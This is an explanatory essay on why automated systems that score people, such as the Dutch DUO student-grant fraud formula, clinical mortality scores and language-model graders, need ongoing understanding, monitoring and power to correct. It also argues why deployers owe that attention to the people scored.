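# Why automated systems that score people should not be left unattended, and what monitoring them requires

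## What does it mean to abandon a system that scores people?

A scoring system is an automated system that gives a person a score, grade, class or recommendation, which someone then uses in a decision about that person. Hospitals use scoring systems to pick out patients at risk, lenders to rank borrowers, and public agencies to choose whom to investigate for fraud. A scoring system may be a few rules that fit on a page, a statistical model fitted to past records, or a language model that reads a text and grades it. The organisation that builds or sells the system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it on people is its deployer. A scoring system can run for years after the people who set it up have moved on to other work, but they or their successors must keep looking after it.

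### One student's score

The Dutch agency that pays student grants, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), used a system of the one-page kind from 2012 to 2023, as both provider and deployer. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and DUO wanted to find those who had only registered at another address. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the whole formula:

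risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 is a factor for the type of education. R2 is a number of points from a table based on age and distance to the parents' address. R3 is a correction of up to 30 points that depends on the ages in DUO's and the municipality's records, and its table starts at age 21.

A 19-year-old student who lives seven kilometres from her parents, for example, gets 65 points for age and distance and no correction. The rest of her score depends on what she studies.

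| Type of education | Factor | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational, levels 1–2 | 1.2 | 78 | High |
| Vocational, levels 3–4 | 1.1 | 72 | High |
| Higher professional | 1.0 | 65 | High |
| University | 0.8 | 52 | Medium |

DUO counted 60 points or more as "high risk", which made 60 a threshold, a score at which the treatment of a person changes. The threshold was soft. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), caseworkers chose mainly from the top three bands, which began at 40 points, and a higher score made it more likely that anyone looked at a student at all. Caseworkers then applied other criteria. A house visit was more likely if the student lived with a relative and less likely if they lived in student housing. Passing over a high-scoring student for such a reason was an override, a human decision that departs from the score. If the student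 was not passed over, inspectors could arrive unannounced, and DUO could then reclaim the extra money and add a fine. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that officials visited almost 27,000 students in those years and accused almost 10,000 of fraud.

A score is checked against an outcome, which is a later fact or expert judgement. Here the outcome was whether the student really lived at her address. Holstege and colleagues had that fact for only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in their data, about one in a hundred. The scores also could not have been tested for calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. In a calibrated system, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk turn out to have the outcome. DUO's scores were points, not percentages, so a score of 78 gave no predicted rate of misuse to compare with the observed rate.

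Other systems also use data to produce a score and apply a threshold to reach a decision. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania Health System that estimates a cancer patient's chance of dying and prompts the oncologist to discuss end-of-life wishes. The British Department for Work and Pensions runs a model on applicants for an advance on Universal Credit, a state benefit. Over three years, its staff rejected around 7,000 requests after the model had flagged them and an agent had reviewed them, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. An online platform may estimate a user's age from behaviour and restrict the account if the estimate is below 18. The person scored cannot tell from any of these decisions whether the score behind it was any good.

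### Three requirements

DUO's formula scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced 61 million euros in compensation. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reported that DUO had also failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked. Caseworkers relied on the scores throughout, so the system was abandoned only in the sense that DUO did not evaluate it.

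A scoring system is abandoned when it stays in use but nobody understands it, checks it or can correct it. For as long as a system is in use, someone must understand it, someone must measure how it performs, and someone must have the power to correct or stop it.

Understanding a scoring system means knowing the basis for its formula as well as the formula itself. Anyone at DUO could see that the lowest levels of vocational education multiplied a score by 1.2, but the designers had based the formula on "experiences" and "common sense", and Amnesty International found that DUO never substantiated it. Measurement means comparing many scores with their outcomes or, where outcomes are missing, at least recording who gets flagged and how often. Power includes the practical means to act, such as a contract that allows changes and another way to do the work. DUO's superiors had this power all along,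 and when journalists published their suspicions in June 2023, the education minister halted the system at once and told DUO to select students at random instead.

On this demanding reading, a system counts as abandoned if even one of the three requirements is missing, because they depend on each other. A minister who can stop a system has no reason to do so if nobody reports a figure that looks wrong, and the figure is of little use to someone who cannot say what the system was supposed to achieve.

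### Abandonment and retirement

Some research uses the same word to mean nearly the opposite. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, define algorithm abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop designing, developing or using a system because of its actual or potential harms. They studied 40 systems that critics wanted stopped, 24 of which had been abandoned in this sense by the time they wrote. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, widen the definition to include decisions to stop for any reason, such as cost or a lack of data, and treat these decisions as neither good nor bad in themselves.

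Deliberately ending a system's use is better called "retirement", so that "abandonment" can mean continuing to use a system without paying attention to it. A case in Johnson and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. Arkansas introduced an algorithm that set hours of home care for people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Many disabled people lost hours, and when one of them asked why, nobody in the state could explain. A state court later invalidated the algorithm, and its use ended about three years after that first complaint. Johnson and colleagues would say that Arkansas abandoned the system when it stopped using it. By the norm above, Arkansas had already abandoned the system at the start, when it was cutting people's care and no official understood how, and the court's ruling led to its retirement.

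### Three ways to examine the same faulty score

Suppose that vocational students misused the grant no more often than university students of the same age who lived equally far from their parents. Then the factor of 1.2 is wrong, and so is the 19-year-old's score of 78. Whether anyone finds the mistake depends on how they check the system.

In a case review, a person examines one score or decision. A reviewer opens the student's file, confirms her age, address and course, multiplies 65 by 1.2 to get 78, and finds no error. If an inspector visits and finds her at home, the review clears her, but the factor stays the same for the next student. Appeals at DUO worked this way. Journalists reported that over 6,000 students appealed and one in five succeeded, but none of those successes changed the formula.

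System monitoring means repeatedly measuring how a system performs over many cases while it is in use. Each year, DUO could have counted how many visits uncovered misuse for each type of education. If vocational students with 78 points proved honest as often as university students with 52, DUO could have seen the problem with scoring by education type within a year or two, provided inspectors also visited enough students with low scores.

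An audit is an examination at one point in time, usually by someone who does not run the system. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit had aggregate figures on students' origins from the national statistics office, which DUO's own files lacked. It could use these to examine a subgroup, a part of the scored population whose results are looked at separately. Holstege and colleagues later repeated the exercise without giving the software any data on origin. The software sorted the 2014 students into clusters that differed as much as possible in how often the formula rated them high risk. In one cluster, with many vocational students living close to their parents, half were rated high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background. In another, made up entirely of university students, the figures were 3% and 10%. A yearly table by type of education would not have shown this.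 Because so few outcomes were known, Holstege and colleagues could measure whom the formula flagged but not how often it was right.

Journalists set all this in motion with a rough form of monitoring. They collected cases from 32 lawyers and found that 367 of the 376 students the lawyers had represented against DUO had a migration background. People who hire a lawyer are not a representative sample of people who get a house visit, so the figure is weak evidence about the formula. But each lawyer's files contained only part of the pattern, and DUO, which had all the files, had not looked for it.

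### Hard cases

A fixed formula can still need all three kinds of attention, even though nobody retrains it and no update can break it. In 2015 the Dutch government replaced the grant with a loan for new students in higher education, while vocational students kept the grant. DUO considered adjusting its system and decided against it. The shares that Holstege and colleagues report for the data they held back for testing imply that the formula rated about 20% of the students it could score as high risk in 2014 and about 39% in 2019. The share could rise without any change to the formula because the mix of students had changed. This is one form of drift, a change over time in the people scored, the data about them, or the relation between the data and the outcome. The higher share was not necessarily an error, since the formula gave vocational students higher factors by design. But a label that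 covers two students in five narrows a search much less than one that covers one in five, and someone should have had to decide whether that was acceptable.

A system is also abandoned when it has a dashboard that nobody reads. Software may recalculate an error rate every night, but this meets the requirement of measurement only if a person reads the rate, knows what value would be too high, and can take it to someone able to act. No one has described such a dashboard at DUO, but DUO did receive warnings, and failing to investigate a warning has the same effect as leaving a dashboard unread. Amnesty International counts several credible signals of discrimination between 2010 and 2023 that DUO did not properly investigate, some from its own employees and some from lawyers. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* also mentions complaints that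 the checks were too strict, which apparently nobody acted on.

A system can still be abandoned when a clerk signs off every score, though this case is less clear-cut. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the British legal campaign group Foxglove, describes a careful version of sign-off. The algorithm gives each benefit claimant a risk score, and a caseworker then reviews every case without seeing the score, from a random mix of high and low ones. This protects the claimant from a caseworker who simply defers to the machine. But even after years in the job, the caseworker might not know whether high scores are right more often than low ones. The department could find out quite easily, since blind review of a random mix is close to a designed experiment, but someone has to pool the decisions and compare them. Sign-off alone only repeats the review of individual cases,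 which is a limited check on errors.

### From Frankenstein to "set it and forget it"

In this field, the idea that makers can be at fault for what happens after they make something goes back to the political theorist Langdon Winner's reading of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Winner pointed out that the films explain the disaster with a criminal brain, which isn't in the book. In the book, Victor Frankenstein brings his creature to life, panics, runs from the room and makes no arrangements to look after it. Winner took the novel to be about things that people create "not in a context of sufficient care". He thought the neglect had a deeper cause than one man's cowardice, which is that people want to use a device without having to think about how it works. In that sense, he thought, technology is a "license to forget". If he was right, an agency that automates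 a selection should expect its attention to lapse, because saving attention was part of the purpose.

Winner's list of remedies included technologies that non-experts can understand and that people can later change, though he openly doubted the remedies would succeed. These two are close to the requirements of understanding and power. But he would not have been satisfied with the norm as a whole, because he held that whether to use a technology at all matters far more than how it is used, and he suspected that regulation might only make old practices look better administered.

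*Love Your Monsters* (Latour, 2012) is the best-known version of this reading. It argues that Frankenstein's crime was abandoning the creature, not inventing it, a verdict that The New Atlantis faults for playing down hubris. Latour, a French sociologist, was arguing with environmentalists and does not discuss scoring systems. But his general claim also applies to them. He holds that unexpected consequences are normal, and that people who start something remain attached to its consequences and have to follow them through. In *Frankenstein's Problem*, the anthropologist Suchman reaches the same conclusion without the hope of mastery. She argues that controlling the life of technologies is impossible and that the alternative is continued engagement, because people who cannot control a thing still have a part in what becomes of it. The norm for scoring systems requires somewhat more than engagement,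 since a deployer can switch a score off, and it is concerned with the people scored rather than the system.

In current practice the idea appears mostly as a warning against "set it and forget it". The Digital Medicine Society advises hospitals that AI is not that kind of technology. A draft from the Royal College of Radiologists defines surveillance after launch as ongoing monitoring of both the AI tool and the environment it works in. But many AI tools in radiology run with limited means of monitoring, and clinicians have to work out for themselves which outputs to trust, according to *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026).

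In a routine check of Pennsylvania's mortality score, staff found that during the covid-19 pandemic the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study, told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed. The doctors would have had difficulty noticing, because they see no prompt whether the tool has missed a patient or the patient does not need the conversation.

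## Why does a score go wrong when nobody has changed the system?

Pennsylvania's mortality algorithm began to miss more patients even though nobody had altered it. A scoring system applies a rule to data about people, so the quality of its scores depends on the people and the data as well as the rule. To separate the possible causes, let x be the inputs, meaning everything the system receives about a person, such as an age, a blood test or an essay. Let y be the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens (the patient dies within six months, the borrower defaults) and y = 0 if it does not. The system computes a score s = f(x), and the deployer acts when s reaches the threshold.

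Even if f stays exactly the same, these can change:

- P(x), the mix of people, or how often each combination of inputs turns up;
- P(y), the base rate, or how common the outcome is;
- P(y | x), the relation, or how likely the outcome is for people with given inputs.

The base rate is the average of the relation over everyone scored:

P(y = 1) = Σ P(y = 1 | x) × P(x)

If the base rate has changed, then either the mix of people or the relation between their characteristics and the outcome has changed too. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) call a change in the mix, P(x), data drift and a change in the relation, P(y | x), concept drift. People also act on a score, which can change the outcome it predicts and so make the score harder to check.

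### A different mix of people

The share of students that DUO's formula rated as high risk roughly doubled after the student population changed. That change in the population was a change in P(x). If a system gives every kind of person the correct risk, such a change affects only the number of people above the threshold. But most systems work better for some kinds of people than for others. Suppose a system is right for 90% of patients under 65 and 70% of older patients. If older patients go from 20% to 60% of the total, overall accuracy falls from 86% to 78%, even though the system is as accurate as before within each age group.

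The mix and the base rate often change together. *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information* describes a model for child psychiatry consultations that researchers applied to a later group of patients without adjustment. By then, different hospital departments were referring the children, and the share who needed follow-up or psychosocial help had also changed.

### A rarer outcome

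A change in the base rate can make an alarm useless. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people for a condition. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it raises an alarm for 80% of people who have the condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it raises no alarm for 90% of people who don't.

| | 20% have the condition | 5% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 50 |
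| Correct alarms (80% of them) | 160 | 40 |
| People without the condition | 800 | 950 |
| False alarms (10% of them) | 80 | 95 |
| All alarms | 240 | 135 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 30% |

The general formula, with π for the base rate, is:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

The test is identical in both columns. When the condition becomes rarer, there are fewer sick people to produce correct alarms and more healthy people to produce false ones. Staff might not notice, because the total number of alarms goes down. The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which requires that the signs the test measures in people with the condition are much the same as before.

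Something close to this happened with the US Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs score, which estimates the chance that a veteran will enter hospital or die within 90 days and covers more than 5 million people a year. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the scores over several years and compared them with what happened to the veterans. The share of veterans who had either outcome fell from 3.8% in 2017 to 3.0% in 2021. Among those in the top tenth of scores, it fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant an estimated 18,288 additional false alarms.

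The lower base rate accounts for nearly all of this drop in the share of correct alarms. The alarms always cover the top-scoring tenth of veterans, however few veterans will become ill. In both years, that tenth included about 48% of those who later entered hospital or died. With that 48% held constant, the lower base rate alone would reduce the share of correct alarms to about 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues found that several inputs had also shifted during the pandemic, including office visits and telehealth use, but refitting the model without them did not reduce the drift.

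### The same inputs, a different risk

The relation between a system's inputs and the outcome being scored can change. *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)*, guidance from the British medicines regulator, MHRA, gives the example of a system that diagnoses covid-19 from symptoms. When a new variant causes different symptoms, a given set of symptoms no longer indicates the same diagnosis, and the system's rule is out of date.

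A change in the relation between people's answers and the outcome is easy to mistake for a change in the base rate. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* follows a score that researchers fitted to a 2015 survey and applied unchanged to surveys up to 2023. In 2015, 8.6% of the adolescents had attempted suicide, and by 2023 the share was 0.9 percentage points higher. The old score now overestimated the risk, although the higher share alone might have suggested the opposite. Shifts in the adolescents' other answers had raised the average predicted risk by 1.9 points. The remaining difference of −1.0 points must come from a change in the relation, meaning that adolescents who gave the same answers as in 2015 were now less likely to have attempted suicide.

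### Faults upstream

A scoring system uses data sent by a laboratory, a registry or other software, and that data can change while the person stays the same. Hospitals measure creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in two different units, and a value of 1.0 in the first is about 88 in the second. If a hospital switches from a laboratory that uses the first unit to one that uses the second, and nobody converts the numbers, a healthy patient's result will look like severe kidney failure. A check on the range of values would catch that error, but it would miss a new machine that reads 5% higher than the old one, which pushes only the patients just below the threshold over it. Recoding a field can do similar damage, for instance if "no test done" changes from a blank to a zero.

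KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* gives a switch of laboratory providers as a typical reason algorithms fail. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites a 2019 finding that mortality predictions suddenly became less accurate when a hospital changed its electronic record system in 2008. The software usually gives no warning. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) notes that errors in preparing the data can reach a model that otherwise works properly without triggering an alert. The system still returns a score for every person, in the usual format and on time.

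### A new population or a new purpose

A deployer can also cause the change by using an old system somewhere new. A performance figure describes how a system did on the people it was tested on, and it can't be assumed to hold for others. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* reports a test of a commercial mortality score on 150 hospitalized cancer patients, which compared the score with oncologists' answers to whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year. When the score flagged a patient, the oncologist agreed 88% of the time, but the score flagged only 28% of the patients whom the oncologists considered at risk. Because the score was compared with doctors' expectations rather than actual deaths, some of the disagreement may be due to the doctors' errors.

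Universities face the same problem with automated marking. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three language models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They measured agreement with the human marks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best result was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan, and no single model was best at all three. If Manchester Metropolitan had relied on Cambridge's figure, its automated marks would have agreed with human marks less than expected from the first day, without any drift.

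A score can also go wrong when it is used for a new purpose, which can be harder to spot because the people and the data stay the same. Several Veterans Health Administration offices use the Care Assessment Needs score in a quality measure, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. Kolla and colleagues found that 61% of the high-risk veterans who had such a visit in 2018 neither entered hospital nor died within 90 days. This figure had risen to 69% by 2020. A ranking may be good enough to decide which patients a nurse should call first but still be a poor way to judge how well a hospital cares for the dying.

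### Pennsylvania in 2020

Pennsylvania's mortality score went wrong mainly because of its inputs. It predicts death within 180 days and uses a risk threshold of 10%. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) analysed 237,336 appointments at 18 clinics in 2019 and 2020. It compared the 14 months before the pandemic with June to December 2020, treated March to May 2020 as a transition, and adjusted for the existing trend.

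The share of appointments with a high-risk score fell from 35.0% to 28.2%. This appears to be the source of the 7 percentage points that KFF Health News reported as a loss of accuracy. The figure measures a drop in alarms, which would have been correct if the patients had been healthier, but overall mortality was similar in the two periods. The share of dying patients whom the algorithm flagged is a more direct measure of error, and it fell much further, from 58.8% to 42.3%.

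Parikh and colleagues propose that the cause was a change in how patients used health care. Patients' age, other illnesses and insurance type had hardly changed, but more than a quarter of appointments were now remote, up from almost none. The share of appointments without any preceding blood test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. The average predicted risk was 14.0% for patients with blood tests and 1.5% for patients without, so a seriously ill patient who had not had a blood test could receive a reassuring score.

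The missing tests probably do not explain the whole decline. The average predicted risk fell by 2.2 percentage points, and on these averages the additional untested patients account for only about 0.8 points. Patients who still had blood tests may have had fewer of them, or, as Parikh and colleagues acknowledge, the cancers may have differed in ways that the records did not capture.

The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that calibration and overall discrimination did not decline markedly. Discrimination is how well the scores rank people who have the outcome above people who do not. If scores fall overall, the ranking can stay almost intact while many patients move from just above 10% to just below it. Anyone who monitored only the usual measure of ranking could have concluded that the algorithm was still working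 well.

Patients who missed a conversation could receive chemotherapy that they would have declined. Late in 2020 the scores began to return to normal by themselves, presumably because patients resumed their usual visits. The pandemic was an extreme shock, so this case is weak evidence about what happens in an ordinary year.

### How much drift is normal?

Results from studies in 2025 and 2026 are mixed, and some models have aged very well. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers trained a separate version of a model on each year of Hong Kong hospital records from 2008 to 2017, then tested every version on patients from 2018. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. The version trained on ten-year-old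 data reached 0.85, and the one trained on data from the year before reached 0.88. A lung cancer model in *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* stayed calibrated on later patients without adjustment. Even the veterans' score showed no significant drift before the pandemic.

Where models did drift, their rankings usually stayed more accurate than their predicted rates. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* follows a 2016 model that predicts severe tooth loss. By 2024 its AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the number of actual cases, which had matched the prediction almost exactly in 2016, was 21% below it. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports no loss of ranking accuracy on later loans, but the error in the predicted probabilities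 clearly grew. A lender could still use such a model to identify its riskiest applicants, but would set the wrong interest rates if it based them on the predicted chance of default.

If everyone's risk falls by a fifth, the ranking of people stays the same but every predicted rate is too high. Ranking can also get worse. *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* tested two models from the same online therapy service on data from later years. The model that predicted completion still ranked patients about as well as before, but the one that predicted early dropout ranked them less well and was hardly better than assuming the same risk for everyone.

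Other results from credit suggest that the pace of drift depends on the setting. Three models that predict loan default in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) were all somewhat less accurate on later borrowers. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which a model trained on loans from 2008 ran unchanged until 2018. The study's index of accumulated drift reached 26.7, above the alarm level of 20, while the inputs in a comparison set of fraud data barely changed. However, few lenders would leave a model alone for a decade after a financial crisis, and the index measures how much the data changed rather than how many borrowers got a wrong score.

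Most of these studies applied an old model to stored records. This fairly tests whether f still fits the people, but stored records have usually been cleaned, so the studies probably understate the upstream faults that occur in daily use. They do show that a model's age alone is a poor guide to whether it still works.

### When the provider replaces the language model

With a language model, f itself can change while the deployer does nothing. Many schools and employers that use one to grade essays or screen résumés have no copy of it. They send each document to the provider's computers, and the provider chooses which model scores it. To the deployer, a change of model looks like drift, although strictly it isn't, since the people and the data can stay exactly the same.

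Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade the same 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of an older model and its successor, and the average grade shifted in all five by more than chance could explain. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite graded 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The smallest shift was 19 points. If a school's grading software had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, the second group would have scored about three quarters of a standard deviation lower, even if their essays were just as good.

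Version changes can have even larger effects on yes-or-no decisions. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had language models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share rated favourably was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, than with Opus 4.6, released that February. Two versions of Google's Gemini differed by 53 points on 60 papers. No paper did better with the newer version in either comparison. Stating in the prompt that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not help, since the two Opus versions then differed by 79 points on a smaller sample. Here too the ranking changed less than the level. On another 57 papers, the two versions' rankings correlated at 0.73, although their shares of favourable ratings were 44 points apart.

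Newer models are not always stricter, so a deployer cannot rely on lowering the threshold after each update. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer models in three downloadable pairs. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than the older one. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Adjusting the threshold cannot fix this, because the scores no longer distinguish most of the proposals. The model still wrote a specific and sensible comment on each proposal, so a person reading the comments would have had no reason to suspect the scores.

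Résumé screening has the same weakness. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that the suitable cutoff on a 100-point scale ranged from 53 to 73 depending on the language model. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave higher average scores than its successor GPT-5.2. An employer that kept the same cutoff after such an update would shortlist fewer people without having decided to.

A provider may announce a new version of a model, but it can make smaller changes without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first word fragment in each reply. They detected 9 likely changes across 14 models at one hosting company and 11 across 71 at another. Their method cannot distinguish a retrained model from new hardware, and it does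 not measure whether anyone's score would have changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) comes closer to measuring that by repeating queries daily. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral judgements than usual.

Deployers should ask for a fixed version, but this only postpones the problem, because the provider can withdraw it. The provider of one of Sunkavalli's 12 graders withdrew it during the study.

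Prompts also affect scores, including prompts the deployer never sees, because software built around a language model usually adds its own instructions. When Guo replaced those instructions with a single line, the share of favourable ratings from Opus 4.6 dropped from 82% to 57%, while Opus 5.5 rated all 24 papers as before. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) added a short passage telling the model to be a strict grader. The passage made the marks of 14 out of 17 open models unusable, and three of them stopped grading altogether. The cause was two sentences about withholding credit, including "never give partial credit".

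*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that rephrasing the prompt generally made little difference. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a ban on partial credit changes the meaning of an instruction and a paraphrase keeps it. But paraphrasing is not always harmless. When Sunkavalli reworded the grading instructions, the order of the models from lenient to severe stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English.

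### Decay and original faults

All of this concerns scores that get worse after launch. A score can also be wrong from the first day, and then a comparison with launch performance will not reveal it. If E(t) is the system's error at time t and E(0) is its error at launch, then

E(t) = E(0) + [E(t) − E(0)]

A chart of change since launch leaves out any error the system already had at launch. If the system was badly wrong then and is equally wrong today, the chart shows a flat line.

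A comparison over time can leave out a lot, as the veterans' score shows. The comparison reveals that the share of its alarms that were correct fell by 4 percentage points, but not that around 82% of the alarms were already false in the earliest year. That is not necessarily a fault, since a cheap and harmless intervention can justify many false alarms. But someone has to make that judgement, and they will not be prompted to by looking at a chart of changes. Likewise, Pennsylvania's algorithm was already missing about 41% of dying patients before the pandemic.

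Automated marking provides a clearer example of a fault that was present from the start. Corsi and colleagues found that all three of their language models pulled marks towards the middle, scoring the weakest assignments too high and the strongest too low. Averaging the three models did not remove the error because they shared it. A university could monitor such a system for years and find it stable while it continued to undermark the best students.

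Launch tests can miss faults of this kind if they rely on a measure such as correlation, which ignores a constant difference in severity. Sunkavalli's 12 automated graders all had similar correlations with human grades, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the most lenient and the most severe differed by 219 points on average. Judged against the human grades at a pass mark of 600, one of the severe graders wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Adjusting it with 100 human-graded essays reduced this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16%.

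A deployer can also mistake a system that never worked well for one that has got worse. If a hospital's first results are worse than the provider's test results from another population, the system may never have worked as well for the hospital's patients. Going back to an earlier version would not help in that case, though it might after a bad update. To tell whether performance has fallen or was poor from the start, a deployer needs its own measurement from the first weeks of use and an outside standard, such as later outcomes or marks from people who have not seen the score. DUO had never substantiated its formula, so it had no measure of performance at launch to compare later results with.

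## Why would anyone owe continued attention to the people being scored?

DUO could have measured how well its formula worked, at launch and every year afterwards. It does not follow that DUO owed this to the students. A bad score might just be bad luck for the person who gets it, or a waste of the deployer's own money. The main argument that it is more than that has four premises:

1. Scores affect what people receive.
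2. Accuracy at launch does not guarantee accuracy later.
3. The people scored can seldom see an error.
4. The deployer can find errors at tolerable cost.

The deployer owes the people being scored a search for hidden harm. This conclusion also depends on the moral principle that people who expose others to a hidden harm must look for it if they could find it without excessive burden. A landlord, for example, has to have the gas boiler checked because the tenants cannot smell carbon monoxide. Landlords and deployers both owe a reasonable effort to find problems, but they do not promise that the boiler will never fail or that every score will be right.

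### Are the premises true?

Deployers often object to the first premise on the grounds that the score only advises and a person decides. That is formally true, but it can mean little when there are many cases. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied almost 4.2 million job applications that one company, pymetrics, scored for 156 employers. Applicants played short online games, and a model turned their results into "recommend" or "do not recommend". The employers still chose whom to interview, but each position drew 2,404 applications on average, more than anyone could read, so the researchers count "do not recommend" as a rejection. About 42% of applications received that result. The objection is stronger where cases are few. If a doctor would do the same thing whatever the score, the first premise is false for that system, though the hospital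 then has little apparent reason to use it.

The second premise supports monitoring even though some models have stayed accurate for a decade, because a deployer cannot tell whether its model is one of them without checking. In 2017, Epic, a large American provider of electronic health records, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The tool may have been that weak in those hospitals from the first day, but this makes no difference to a patient with sepsis, so the argument applies equally to original faults.

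One objection to the third premise is that people know their own lives better than any deployer does, but this knowledge often doesn't let them detect a system's errors. A student whom DUO wrongly accused of living with her parents knew where she lived, but she could not see that the formula selected vocational students too often. Many errors also leave people nothing to notice, as when Pennsylvania's mortality score failed to prompt a conversation. An unfairly rejected job applicant gets the same email as every other rejected applicant. Applicants in the pymetrics data made an average of 1.24 applications each, so most had no second result to compare.

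People who work with a system every day can miss its errors too. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 specialists for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. One imagined a tool that worked badly for middle-aged Muslim women. A nurse might notice the problem with one patient, and another nurse might notice it with a different patient months later, but each would take it for a one-off. Another specialist recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to remark that the data made no sense. Twenty-one interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that working closely with a system is not enough to ensure that people catch its errors.

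The hiring data also show how hard it can be to see an error in the records themselves. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, and American regulators may suspect discrimination when it is below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that about one in ten had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, by more than chance would explain. Those positions had received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. No applicant could have discovered this, and even someone with all the records had to separate them by position to see it.

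The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because monitoring costs money that could help the same people in other ways. A hospital might hire an analyst with money that could have paid for a nurse. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* warns that staff at hospitals with few resources may not be able to take on the work of monitoring without displacing services.

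Checking a score also benefits the hospital, because a bad score can send nurses to the wrong patients and waste time the hospital is paying for. A deployer should count checking as part of the cost of the system, and should not install a system it cannot afford to maintain. But that rule is too strict when having no score would be worse for patients than having an unchecked one, as may be true at a poor hospital. Such a hospital owes its patients whatever checking it can afford, which may not be much. One hospital's chief medical informatics officer told Owens and colleagues that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and that it began by deciding to check each model once a year.

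### Does a lender owe anyone a good score?

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion may not hold for every deployer. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a lender whose scoring tool is bad at finding people who will repay does not wrong the good borrowers it turns away. The lender is failing at its own aim of making money, and nobody has a duty to others to pursue their own profit efficiently. On this view, an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but has not wronged anyone.

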